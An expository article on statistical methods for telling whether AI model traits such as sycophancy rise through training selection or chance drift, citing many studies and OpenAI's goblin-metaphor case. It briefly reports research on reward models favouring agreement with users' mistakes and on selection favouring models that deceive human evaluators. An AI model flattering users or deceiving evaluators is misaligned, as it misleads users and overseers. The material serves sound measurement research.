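A developer with replicates can test the trend better, because it has measured directly how much results vary by chance. Suppose each release inherits from the last and adds new random variation with a spread of 4 points. After four releases, a random walk will typically be 8 points from its start, so a rise of 18 points has a z of 2.25 and a p-value of about 0.02, whether the series is steady or jagged. The steady series' earlier p-value of 0.004 was therefore too low. With a spread of 4 points, four changes as even as 4, 3, 6 and 5 would appear only about one time in 25, so the p-value was low partly because the changes happened to be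 so even.

### A trend test on real releases

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) ran a trend test on real AI models. It asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and gave each model every prompt eight times. It scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with all the other models'. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the answers were on average half as likely among the other models.

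Parikh tested the trend on 58 models in six lineages (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek). Later models tended to give more conventional answers, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between release order and unusualness. To see whether chance could explain this, he shuffled the release order within each lineage 20,000 times. About 4% of the shuffles produced a correlation at least as strong, so the result was narrowly significant at the 5% level.

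The trend across all six lineages disappeared once Parikh controlled for model tier, meaning a model's place in its company's range. The mix of tiers in the series had probably changed over time, which can create a trend by itself. Differences within a generation are large enough to do this. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 bits and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.19, a gap of 0.57 bits, while the GPT lineage fell by only about 0.8 bits from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol. A researcher who compared a large model from one year with a small one from the next could easily mistake a difference in tier for a trend.

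The lineages also behaved differently. Gemini's score fell from 2.11 to 1.13 bits, while Claude's fell from 2.29 to 1.00 and then rose again in its fifth generation. A trend that holds for eight releases can still reverse at the ninth, and a single p-value for the whole lineage would not show the reversal.

Shuffling the scores has the advantage of not assuming a bell curve, but it treats every order as equally likely. That holds for random scatter but not for a random walk, where each score builds on the previous one. The test also needs enough releases. Four scores have 24 possible orders, two of which rise or fall perfectly, so even a perfect trend has a p-value of 0.083. With five releases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.017.

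Pooling several companies' lineages, as Parikh did, provides more data, but the lineages may not be independent. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared how 32 models from six families answered 10,000 prompts and found that the families became more alike over time. If all the companies train their models on the same web pages, or learn from one another's models, six parallel trends might have a single cause.

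Openly available models offer far more steps to test. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, many of them fine-tuned from earlier models. They found consistent directions of change from parent to offspring, such as a move from several languages towards English only. They used the models' descriptions and did not test behaviour. Giving a frozen trait test to a few hundred parents and their offspring would provide hundreds of changes instead of four.

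### What a rejected null leaves open

When a test rejects drift, the scores have probably moved in one direction for some systematic reason, but that reason may have nothing to do with a reward for the trait. For example, the parameter s in Guerrero Montero and colleagues' work combines every factor that pushes a variant up or down, so researchers can't separate those factors using its value alone.

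The test itself can also shift scores, for example if each new model is better at recognising tests than the last, or has seen more discussion of the public prompts in training. Running the frozen test on every release in the same week is affordable but removes neither problem. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran fixed public tests on four years of models for a few dollars per model or less. The paper found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, which could reflect deliberate training, greater ability or something else that changed between generations.

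Changes in the training data can also cause a trend. If each year's web pages contain more text written by agreeable chatbots, each new base model may start out slightly more agreeable, and the trait will rise with every release even if the training recipe stays the same.

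## Finding out whether training favoured the trait

Trait scores show only the outcome of training, so even a clear trend doesn't show what caused it. A developer has better evidence in its training records. Selection gives some outputs more weight than others, and the records show whether outputs with the trait got more weight. This check needs no replicates and little compute, but outsiders can rarely run it.

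### The selection differential

Suppose a model writes six answers to a prompt, a judge keeps two, and the next model trains on those two. Two of the six answers flatter the user, and the judge keeps one that does and one that doesn't. Flattering answers make up 33% of the candidates and 50% of the kept answers. The difference of 17 percentage points is the selection differential, which is the average trait score of the outputs kept for training minus the average for all the candidates.

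The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, shows how this number contributes to the total change in a trait:

> Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait score of one answer, and Δz̄ is the change in the average score from the candidates to the next model's answers. The relative fitness w is how much an answer counts in training compared with the average candidate. With two of six answers kept, w is 3 for a kept answer and 0 for a discarded one. Δz is the change from an answer's score to the score of whatever descends from it in the next model.

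The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, and it equals the selection differential. In the example, the average of w times z is 3/6, or 0.50, and subtracting the average trait score of 0.33 gives 0.17, or 17 points. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average change between what training kept and what the next model does. If the next model flatters in 45% of its answers, this term is −5 points, so the trait has risen 12 points in all.

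Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation and explains why AI systems differ from organisms. Genetic mutations are small and random, whereas an AI design can differ greatly from the last one in a particular direction. The transmission term can therefore be large, and it includes the effect of a new base model trained on more agreeable text.

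Because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms, it holds for any data and can't by itself show that selection occurred. What a researcher learns comes from measuring the two terms separately. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, did this with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They followed three traits for 14,000 generations:

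- The amount of information in a program about its environment had a clearly positive selection term and a clearly negative transmission term, because selection favoured information and most mutations destroyed it.
- Program length was under weak selection, and both terms were small.
- A neutral marker, the difference in frequency between two instructions that did nothing, had both terms close to zero, as drift predicts.

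The result for information also shows that a trait can be under strong selection while its average barely changes. A flattery score might stay at 12% over three releases because some training rewards flattery and other training pushes equally hard against it. If the developer then weakened the opposing training, flattery would rise even though the reward for it hadn't changed.

Animal breeders use a simpler formula, the breeder's equation:

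> R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the selection differential, R is the response (the change in the average from one generation to the next), and h² is the heritability (the share of the trait's variation that comes from inherited genetic differences). Models have no genes, but a developer can estimate a similar number by dividing the response by the selection differential. If the kept answers scored 10 points above the candidates and the next model's score rose by 8, training passed on 80% of the difference.

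### Forecasting a trait from what the judge keeps

An experiment published in July 2026 tested how well these quantities predict real training. The researcher fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have one of two traits. The first was a preference for risky gambles, scored as the share of answers that chose the gamble. The second was insecure coding, scored from 0 to 1 by how insecure the model's descriptions of its own coding habits were.

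Each model then went through repeated rounds of selection. In each round, it wrote six candidate answers to each prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it rated highest, and the model trained on those. The researcher measured the trait on separate prompts before the next round. The runs varied in who judged, where the candidates came from and what the judge compared them with.

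The simplest rule was that the model's next score would equal the average score of the kept answers, which amounts to a heritability of 1. Over 340 rounds, the rule's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The gain is modest, but a trait has little time to change in one round.

The selection differential itself was predictable before the judge had chosen anything:

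> kept average − candidate average ≈ spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates for one prompt. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement explained 80% of the variance in the actual differences. The formula needs no third factor because, if the judge's ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the two highest of six ratings average about one standard deviation above the mean of all six. If the judge kept only the highest-rated candidate, the effect would be about 1.3 times the product.

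To forecast whole runs, the researcher measured spread, agreement and the mix of candidates in the first round, then applied the rule repeatedly with those values fixed. The predicted final scores were off by 0.118 on average. A forecast of no change was off by 0.431, so the traits moved by nearly half the scale on average. The first round therefore contained most of the information about where a run would end.

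Chance still had a visible effect. The researcher added noise to the simulation at three points: the trait score came from a limited number of answers, the judge's choices varied around the predicted difference, and training brought the model only close to the average of the kept answers. The simulated runs then changed direction 1.22 times on average, compared with 1.20 for the real runs. The final scores of the simulated runs had a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370 for the real runs. Forecast ranges meant to contain 80% of the final scores contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide.

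The researcher also changed the judge in the middle of a run, after one model had climbed almost to the top of the risk scale under a judge based on the original model. The new judge always preferred the least risky answer, which set the agreement to −1, and the trait fell. In another run, the candidates had become nearly identical, so the judge had nothing to choose between. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the trait began to move again. Each intervention was tried only once, but both changes in the trait went the way the formula predicts.

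The method has so far been tried only on two small models, two deliberately installed traits and short runs. Training directly on kept answers is also the simplest form of selection, whereas commercial developers combine many datasets and reward signals.

### Telling a preference from a lucky choice

A judge that ignores the trait will still sometimes keep answers that show it, so a selection differential above zero may be chance. It is fairly easy to calculate how large a chance difference would be. Suppose the spread is 0.25 and the agreement is 0.4. The predicted shift is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.10 per round. If the judge instead kept two of six answers at random for each of 100 prompts, the typical shift would be:

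> √(0.25² / 2 × 4/5 / 100) = 0.016

The formula divides by 2 because the judge keeps two answers, and the factor of 4/5 corrects for choosing them from only six. A shift of 0.10 is more than six times what random choice would typically produce, so chance is a very poor explanation.

The difference also grows over time. After four rounds, random choices would typically have moved the trait by 0.032, because chance shifts partly cancel. Steady selection could have moved it by up to 0.40, although in practice the shift would be smaller because the candidates become more alike.

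With an agreement of only 0.05, the predicted shift is 0.0125, which 100 prompts can't distinguish from chance. With 10,000 prompts, the typical chance shift falls to 0.0016, so the same weak preference is easy to detect. More prompts couldn't reduce the between-run spread when researchers compared finished models, but they help here because researchers are testing whether the judge favoured the trait in this run, and each prompt adds a separate choice by the judge.

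A clear preference in one run doesn't prove that the trait has consolidated. In the July experiment, one set of runs differed only in the random seed, and the trait rose in some and fell in others. The judge's agreement depends on which candidates it is given, and training keeps changing the candidates, so small chance differences early on grew until the judge was selecting for the trait in some runs and against it in others. Each run's records could show a real selection differential, but its direction was due to chance. A developer that looked at only one run would wrongly expect the next to go the same way. Developers should log agreement in every round, but they also need replicates to see whether the preference recurs.

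### When training uses rewards instead of choices

Reinforcement learning weights answers by their reward instead of keeping some and discarding the rest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the Price equation's selection term has a close counterpart here. If training finds the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model, then for each prompt:

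> change in trait = Cov(z, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Here r is the reward, β sets how strongly training optimises for it, and e^(βr) acts as an answer's fitness. The covariance and the average are taken over answers from the starting model, so a developer can in principle predict the direction of the change before training.

For a trait that an answer either shows or doesn't, the formula becomes:

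> change in trait = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / m̄

Here p is the share of answers that show the trait at the start, m₁ and m₀ are the average fitness of answers with and without it, and m̄ is the average fitness of all answers. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken claim in 12% of its answers. If the answers that agree have 1.61 times the average fitness of those that don't, the rate rises to 18%. If the model never agreed at the start, p would be zero and the same reward would not change the rate.

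Shapira and colleagues then measured how real reward models score agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received higher rewards on average.

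To check whether this predicted behaviour, they had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, so the direction of the reward gap predicted the direction of the change. However, this tested only choosing among finished answers, and the formula for training itself assumes a perfect optimiser.

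A count of prompts also can't show whether agreement will rise overall, because a few large gaps may outweigh many small ones. The average reward can mislead even within one prompt, because when β is high, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can raise agreement even if most agreeing answers score poorly. Using the weights that training gave to each answer is safer than comparing average rewards.

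### Why the answers must come from the same prompt

A trait can correlate with success without training passing it on. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, over 26 breeding seasons. About 40% died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive this period. Body mass was partly heritable, so the breeder's equation predicts heavier birds over time. But earlier work on the same population found no change in average mass.

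Hajduk and colleagues used family trees to separate inherited differences from the effects of the environment. They found no evidence that genes for greater mass were associated with genes for survival. Mass and survival varied together across years and within seasons, which suggests that conditions affected both. The genetic estimate was imprecise, but it does not support the idea that greater mass itself kept the birds alive.

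For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the season. Suppose 80% of answers to people who share poems are flattering, and the average reward is 8. Only 10% of answers to tax questions are flattering, and the average reward is 4. On both kinds of prompt, flattering answers earn half a point less than other answers, so training that compares answers to the same prompt, as many methods do, will make flattery rarer. But if a researcher pools all the answers, flattery will seem to be associated with higher reward. The researcher should therefore calculate the covariance within each prompt and then average the results.

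### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In April 2026 OpenAI described how it had traced its models' goblin and gremlin metaphors to their source. The company first noticed the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

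These figures couldn't separate selection from drift. A word may become more common in a new training run by chance, and the researcher had chosen these two words because they already seemed common. The figures also came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic instead of a fixed test, so a change in what people asked could have affected them.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT offered several personalities at the time, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its responses mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of the others. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. The concentration suggested that Nerdy was involved, but it was not yet evidence that training had favoured the habit, because Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language and might have produced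 the goblins on their own.

OpenAI then measured selection by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the creature words had no effect on the reward, those answers should have scored higher in about half.

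The strength of this evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI didn't give. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, a reward with no tendency to favour creatures would reach 16 or more about once in 75 tries. OpenAI also examined several reward signals and reported the one that stood out, which makes a chance finding more likely. But that reward belonged to the same personality in which the goblins were concentrated, and coincidence is unlikely to explain both findings. The published figure shows only how often the reward favoured creatures, not by how much, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how large a rise the reward should have caused.

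The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins had also become more common outside it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. In the Price equation, the rise outside Nerdy counts as transmission, because training did not reward mentions of goblins there.

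The company then searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These findings suggest a loop in which reward makes the habit more common, the model's answers become training examples, and those examples strengthen the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex against mentioning them.

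The later rise fits inheritance through the training examples, but the old reward may also have been active during part of GPT-5.5's training, and the account doesn't separate the two. OpenAI also didn't report retraining a model without the reward or repeating the training with it. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after Nerdy was retired, but that only removed the instructions that brought out the habit and didn't change the model's weights. Selection is still by far the best explanation, but we don't know how much of the rise would have disappeared in control runs without the reward.

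### Traits that accompany a rewarded one

A reward may favour a trait only because the trait often appears alongside something else. Suppose a reward responds only to warmth, with a correlation of 0.4. If flattery correlates with warmth at 0.5 and has no other connection with the reward, then it correlates with the reward at 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. With a spread of 0.25, the judging loop described earlier would raise flattery by about 0.05 per round.

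To find out which trait the reward responds to, a researcher can score the answers on both traits and estimate each one's effect on the reward while holding the other constant. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows how to write the selection term using these separate effects. Multiplying them by a table of how the traits vary together gives the change in every trait. In the example, the separate effect of flattery would be zero. The calculation covers only measured traits, so if the reward responds to length and nobody recorded it, the effect will wrongly appear under some other trait.

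A more direct method is to change only one trait of an answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more flattering, vaguer, heavier in jargon or more like a list. Rewriting can itself change an answer's quality, so they also had the model rewrite each altered answer to undo the change. They then checked which of the two rewritten versions a reward model scored higher.

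The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Among 2,500 pairs from the data that had trained these models, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was laid out as one. We can't tell from that count alone whether people liked lists or whether better answers happened to contain them, but the rewriting test shows that the reward models, at least, had come to favour the layout itself.

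It is hard to rewrite an answer to be more flattering without also making it longer or warmer, so a researcher should measure the other traits in both the original and the rewrite to check that they stayed the same.

A trait may be rewarded directly or come along with another trait that is rewarded. The difference hardly matters for predicting the next model's score, because the trait's covariance with reward is the same, but it matters a great deal to a developer that wants to remove the trait. Penalising one trait can also increase another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they trained a model with 3 billion weights to give shorter answers. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward and trained the model with four random seeds at each of three settings, including one with no penalty.

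| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

After training with a penalty on length, the model gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also became more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer that relied on that test would have missed the damage. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy didn't change, which makes the penalty a convincing cause. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra tokens (words or parts of words), so a penalty on length discourages it.

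Correlations between traits don't always predict such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers thought were at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts, so a penalty on length might be expected to increase sycophancy. But in the training experiment, the rate at which the model gave way to users did not change significantly. The two tests measured different kinds of agreement, and the correlation was weak. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model whenever someone corrects a reward. This would also show whether a correction to one of them had caused another to rise.

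### Recording the choice between release candidates

Training records don't cover the last step, choosing what to release. OpenAI has described how it does this for ChatGPT. Staff test many small adjustments separately and combine the promising ones into a single candidate, which then goes through automated tests, safety checks and trials by expert staff. Finally, a small number of users try the candidate, and the company looks at their ratings, which answers they prefer and how much they use it.

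Each step in developing a model can select for a trait. Each adjustment that went into the flattering version of GPT-4o had looked beneficial on its own, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy at the time. The company therefore had no record of whether the adjustments it accepted made the model more flattering than those it rejected.

Testing each adjustment separately can easily miss small effects. If five adjustments each raise flattery by one point, all five will probably pass a test with a standard error of 1.1 points, yet the combined model will be about five points more flattering if the effects add up. The developer should test the combined candidate as well as its parts.

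To measure selection at this stage, a developer needs to score every candidate and every adjustment for the trait on the same frozen test, including those it rejected. It should also record the reason for its decision and the results it relied on. Suppose eight candidates agree with users' mistaken claims in 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 14, 15 and 18% of answers, and the developer releases the one at 18%. The average is 13.6%, so the selection differential is 4.4 points.

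That number measures how far the choice moved the trait, but it is weak evidence that the release process favours flattery. A developer that paid no attention to flattery would still pick the most flattering of eight candidates one time in eight. The chance of it doing so at three releases in a row, each with eight candidates, is one in 512. The developer can also check whether users' approval rises with flattery across the candidates, but with only eight, the correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level.

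Choosing models by their test results can also spread traits that the tests reward by mistake. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models whose "beliefs" each had a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models that did better on the test left more copies. When score and value were unrelated, the expected starting share of harmful but high-scoring beliefs was a quarter, and by the end their share had grown to about 35%. Even when the correlation was 0.8, which harmful beliefs took over varied between runs that differed only in their random seeds.

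Harris reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If real ability and deceiving human evaluators each raise a system's chance of being copied, selection favours both. Both results come from highly simplified models, and neither estimates how strong the effect is at any company. A developer could begin to find out by scoring its rejected candidates before deleting them.

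## Repeating the training with the selection removed or reversed

Training records can show that a reward favoured flattery, but not how much of the rise in flattery would have happened anyway. To find that out, a developer has to train the model again without the reward. This is the most direct way to separate selection from drift, but it is usually also the most expensive.

### The four arms

An arm is a group of training runs that share a recipe. Suppose a developer added a reward based on users' ratings, and the rate of agreeing with mistaken claims rose from 12% to 18%. The full experiment has four arms, with several replicates in each:

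- The original arm repeats the newer recipe with new seeds.
- The removed arm leaves out the suspected reward and keeps everything else.
- The reversed arm flips the sign of the reward, so that training penalises what it used to favour.
- The random-choice arm trains on the same number of answers from the same candidates, but picks them by lot. In reinforcement learning, the developer can shuffle the rewards among the answers to each prompt.

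| Arm | If the reward caused the rise | If the trait only drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | averages about 18% | averages about 12% |
| Removed | averages about 12% | averages about 12% |
| Reversed | averages below 12% | averages about 12% |
| Random choice | averages about 12% | averages about 12% |

Under drift, all four arms have the same average, and the 18% arose by chance. If the original and removed arms both average 18%, the newer recipe does raise the trait, but through something other than the suspected reward, such as new data.

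With ten runs per arm and a between-run spread of 4 points, the difference between two arms' averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a six-point difference would be easy to detect. If reversing the reward lowers the trait as much as the reward raised it, the original and reversed arms will differ by 12 points, and the developer will need about a quarter as many runs. But a trait at 12% has little room to fall, and a reversed reward can ruin a model.

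*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports such an experiment on mathematical ability. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on newly generated arithmetic problems. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, changed little and erratically with random ones, and collapsed with inverted ones. Reversal can also work on dispositions. In *value dynamics*, the July experiment with judging loops, replacing the judge with an opposite one reversed the direction of one run.

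Removing a reward changes the pressure on one trait, but it also reduces the overall training pressure, so the model may stay closer to where it started. The random-choice arm avoids this by keeping the amount and kind of training the same and breaking only the link between selection and the trait.

Scores in the random-choice arm may still change. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a well-known case in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised the same model's score by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 points of that gain depended on the rewards being right. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Qwen may have seen the test in training, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The training algorithm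 may also have amplified habits that Qwen already had. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly suggests that some random updates reinforce useful behaviour that the starting model can already produce.

A developer should therefore measure a reward's effect against the random-choice arm's average, not the starting model's score. If flattery rises by six points in the original arm and by four in the random-choice arm, the choice of answers accounts for only two of the six points.

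### A random-choice arm in practice

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, compared several ways of selecting fine-tuning data with random selection. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of a pool of about 300,000 example answers, with three seeds per selection rule. Under one rule they selected examples that were hard for the model to predict, under another those that a scorer rated highly, and under a third a varied set.

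| Selection rule | Task score | Sycophancy errors | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 24.7 | 81.2 | 9.6 |
| Hard to predict | 70.8 | 28.5 | 76.9 | 11.3 |
| High quality | 71.6 | 26.8 | 85.1 | 14.4 |
| Variety | 69.4 | 25.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 |

None of these rules targeted sycophancy, but all three produced more of it than random selection did. Sycophancy rose more under the rules that selected a larger share of examples agreeing with the user's premise. Compared with the whole pool, such examples were 31% more common among the hard-to-predict examples, 22% more common among the high-quality ones and 6% more common among the varied ones.

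The statistics are weaker than they look. Zeng and colleagues counted a behaviour as changed if a 95% interval from resampling the three paired seeds excluded zero. With three seeds, this happens whenever all three differences have the same sign, which chance alone would produce one time in four. They corrected for testing several behaviours, but no correction can make up for having only three pairs. Their summary measure, which divides each change by the standard deviation between random-choice seeds, is only 0.42 for the hard-to-predict rule. Unless they weighted the behaviours unusually, that is less than ordinary seed-to-seed variation. The match between the data and the behaviour is better evidence of selection than the size of the changes is.

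### Parallel change

Biologists who study evolution in the laboratory raise several populations from the same founders under the same conditions. Selection pushes them all in the same direction, whereas drift moves each one independently.

Röder, Kolbenschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Pollution‐Driven Selection in a Non‐Biting Midge*, divided midge larvae among 18 cages. Six cages had copper in the sediment, six received a bacterial mosquito poison called Bti, and six were clean. After about eight generations, the team sequenced larvae from every cage and calculated the convergent correlation, which measures how similarly two populations have changed since the start:

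> convergent correlation = Cov(Δ₁, Δ₂) / (SD(Δ₁) × SD(Δ₂))

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the frequencies of genetic variants in two populations, across many places in the genome. Their correlation is high if the same selection acts on both populations, about zero if the populations drift, and negative if selection pushes them in opposite directions.

The correlations were about as high between cages with different treatments as between cages with the same one. Much of the shared change was therefore unrelated to pollution, and probably came from adapting to the laboratory. To allow for this, Röder and colleagues subtracted the change that treated cages shared with clean ones. In the copper cages with the strongest shared response, selection by copper explained about 6% of the variance in genetic change, with a 95% interval from 2% to 11%. In the Bti cages the estimate was zero, with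 a very wide interval.

A simpler method, counting the genetic variants that changed more than simulated drift in at least four of the six cages, would have misled them. They found 1,551 such variants under copper and 1,932 under Bti, but also 1,706 in the clean cages.

For AI models, researchers can measure the change in many traits and correlate those changes between replicates. Suppose five traits change by 6, 1, −3, 2 and −1 points in one replicate, and by 5, −1, −2, 3 and 0 in another. The convergent correlation is 0.91, so the traits changed in much the same way in both replicates. If replicates in the original arm correlate just as strongly with replicates in the removed arm, the shared change comes from training in general and not from the suspected reward.

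Each replicate's change should be measured against its own test of the starting model. If every replicate uses the same starting scores, any error in those scores will appear in all the changes and create a false correlation between them.

A low correlation doesn't rule out selection, because selection can act differently in each replicate, as it did in some of the July judging loops. For example, a reward for pleasing users might produce compliments in one run and agreement in another.

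### Counting the replicates that rise

The sign test is the simplest test for parallel change in a single trait. If nothing pushes the trait, each replicate is as likely to rise as to fall. With ten replicates, the probability that all move the same way is then 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.002, so ten rises are strong evidence that something is pushing the trait. A split at least as uneven as eight to two has a probability of 0.11, so eight rises could easily be chance. With five replicates, even a unanimous result has a probability of 0.06.

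The test requires the rises to be independent, and they aren't if the developer compares all ten new models with the same old one. If the old model scored low by chance, all ten will probably score higher. If all eleven models were trained with the same recipe, the old one would score lowest one time in 11, whereas ten coin tosses all come up heads one time in 1,024. The developer should instead pair each replicate with its own control run and count the pairs in which the replicate scores higher.

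Researchers often count a replicate only if the trait rises past some threshold, such as 15 points. Chance rarely moves a trait that far, so a sign test, which assumes each replicate has a 50% chance of counting, is the wrong comparison. If five of ten replicates cross the threshold, that is exactly the number expected under the sign test's assumption, but it may be far more than chance would produce.

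The rate of crossings in the random-choice arm is the right baseline for the original arm. Both arms have the same amount of data per model, length of training and frequency of score checks, all of which affect the rate. If five of ten original runs cross the threshold and none of ten random-choice runs do, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two counts, gives a p-value of 0.03. If one random-choice run also crosses it, the p-value is 0.14.

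Biologists can often simulate this comparison instead of running it. *Adaptation of Drosophila to a novel laboratory environment reveals temporally heterogeneous trajectories* (Orozco-terWengel, Kapun and colleagues, 2012) describes three populations of fruit flies kept in new conditions. A sign test on three populations can't give a p-value below 0.25, so the researchers also used the size of the changes and set their cut-off from simulations of drift. Nearly 5,000 genetic variants passed this cut-off after only 15 generations. Nobody has an equally trustworthy simulation of how flattery drifts in a language model, so developers need real control runs.

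### When models learn from their own outputs

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trait grows when each model is trained on the previous model's outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers fine-tuned a model on a few examples to give it a trait, had it write new text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the cycle.

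They used seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model that had it.

No judge picked the best outputs in these cycles, so they work much like a random-choice arm. The team ran 270 trials of free-form document writing across three of the traits and four models. The trait was amplified in only 12 trials (4.4%), and in most of the others it faded or stayed about the same.

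Amplification depended heavily on the amount of data. In a version of the experiment with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples and each later one from 30 or 40. When the first model had learned from 26 examples, the trait had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss held steady.

Drift would behave roughly this way. Under the Wright–Fisher model, a trait that appears in half of the texts typically shifts by about 18 points over four cycles if each model learns from 30 texts, but by only about 3 if it learns from 1,000. The comparison is loose, because the judge scored how strong a trait was, not how many texts showed it. Still, drift alone could easily cross a 15-point threshold with 30 texts per model, but probably not with 1,000.

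Roe and colleagues then repeated several amplified chat cases with new seeds and the same settings. In half of these runs they kept the first model and reseeded only the later cycles. In the other half they retrained the first model too.

| Amplified case | First model kept | First model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hopelessness | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
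| Hopelessness, with weights passed on | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All replication runs | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

If the team had reseeded only the later cycles, the growth of hopelessness would have looked like consolidation. It recurred in eight of ten replicates, far above the 4% rate in the document trials. But it depended on a peculiarity of one first model that later models kept amplifying. A replicate therefore has to start before the first point where chance could have affected the trait.

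Another, more ordinary explanation for the column of zeros is that with a new seed, the first model often never acquired the trait, so later cycles had nothing to amplify. The team had chosen the number of starting examples so that the first model would only just acquire it. For hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 16 raised the first model from the 5% level to the 40% level, and two more took it past 80%. A fairer test would retrain many first models and continue only with those that start at a similar score.

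#### Adding a preference

The results changed when the team added selection through direct preference optimisation. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, so training favoured the ways the latest model differed from the original, including the trait. Each cycle continued from the previous model's weights.

Traits now grew reliably across many settings. Bliss rose strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment only slightly. When each cycle restarted from the original model, with the same kind of preference, the effect mostly disappeared. The exception was when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

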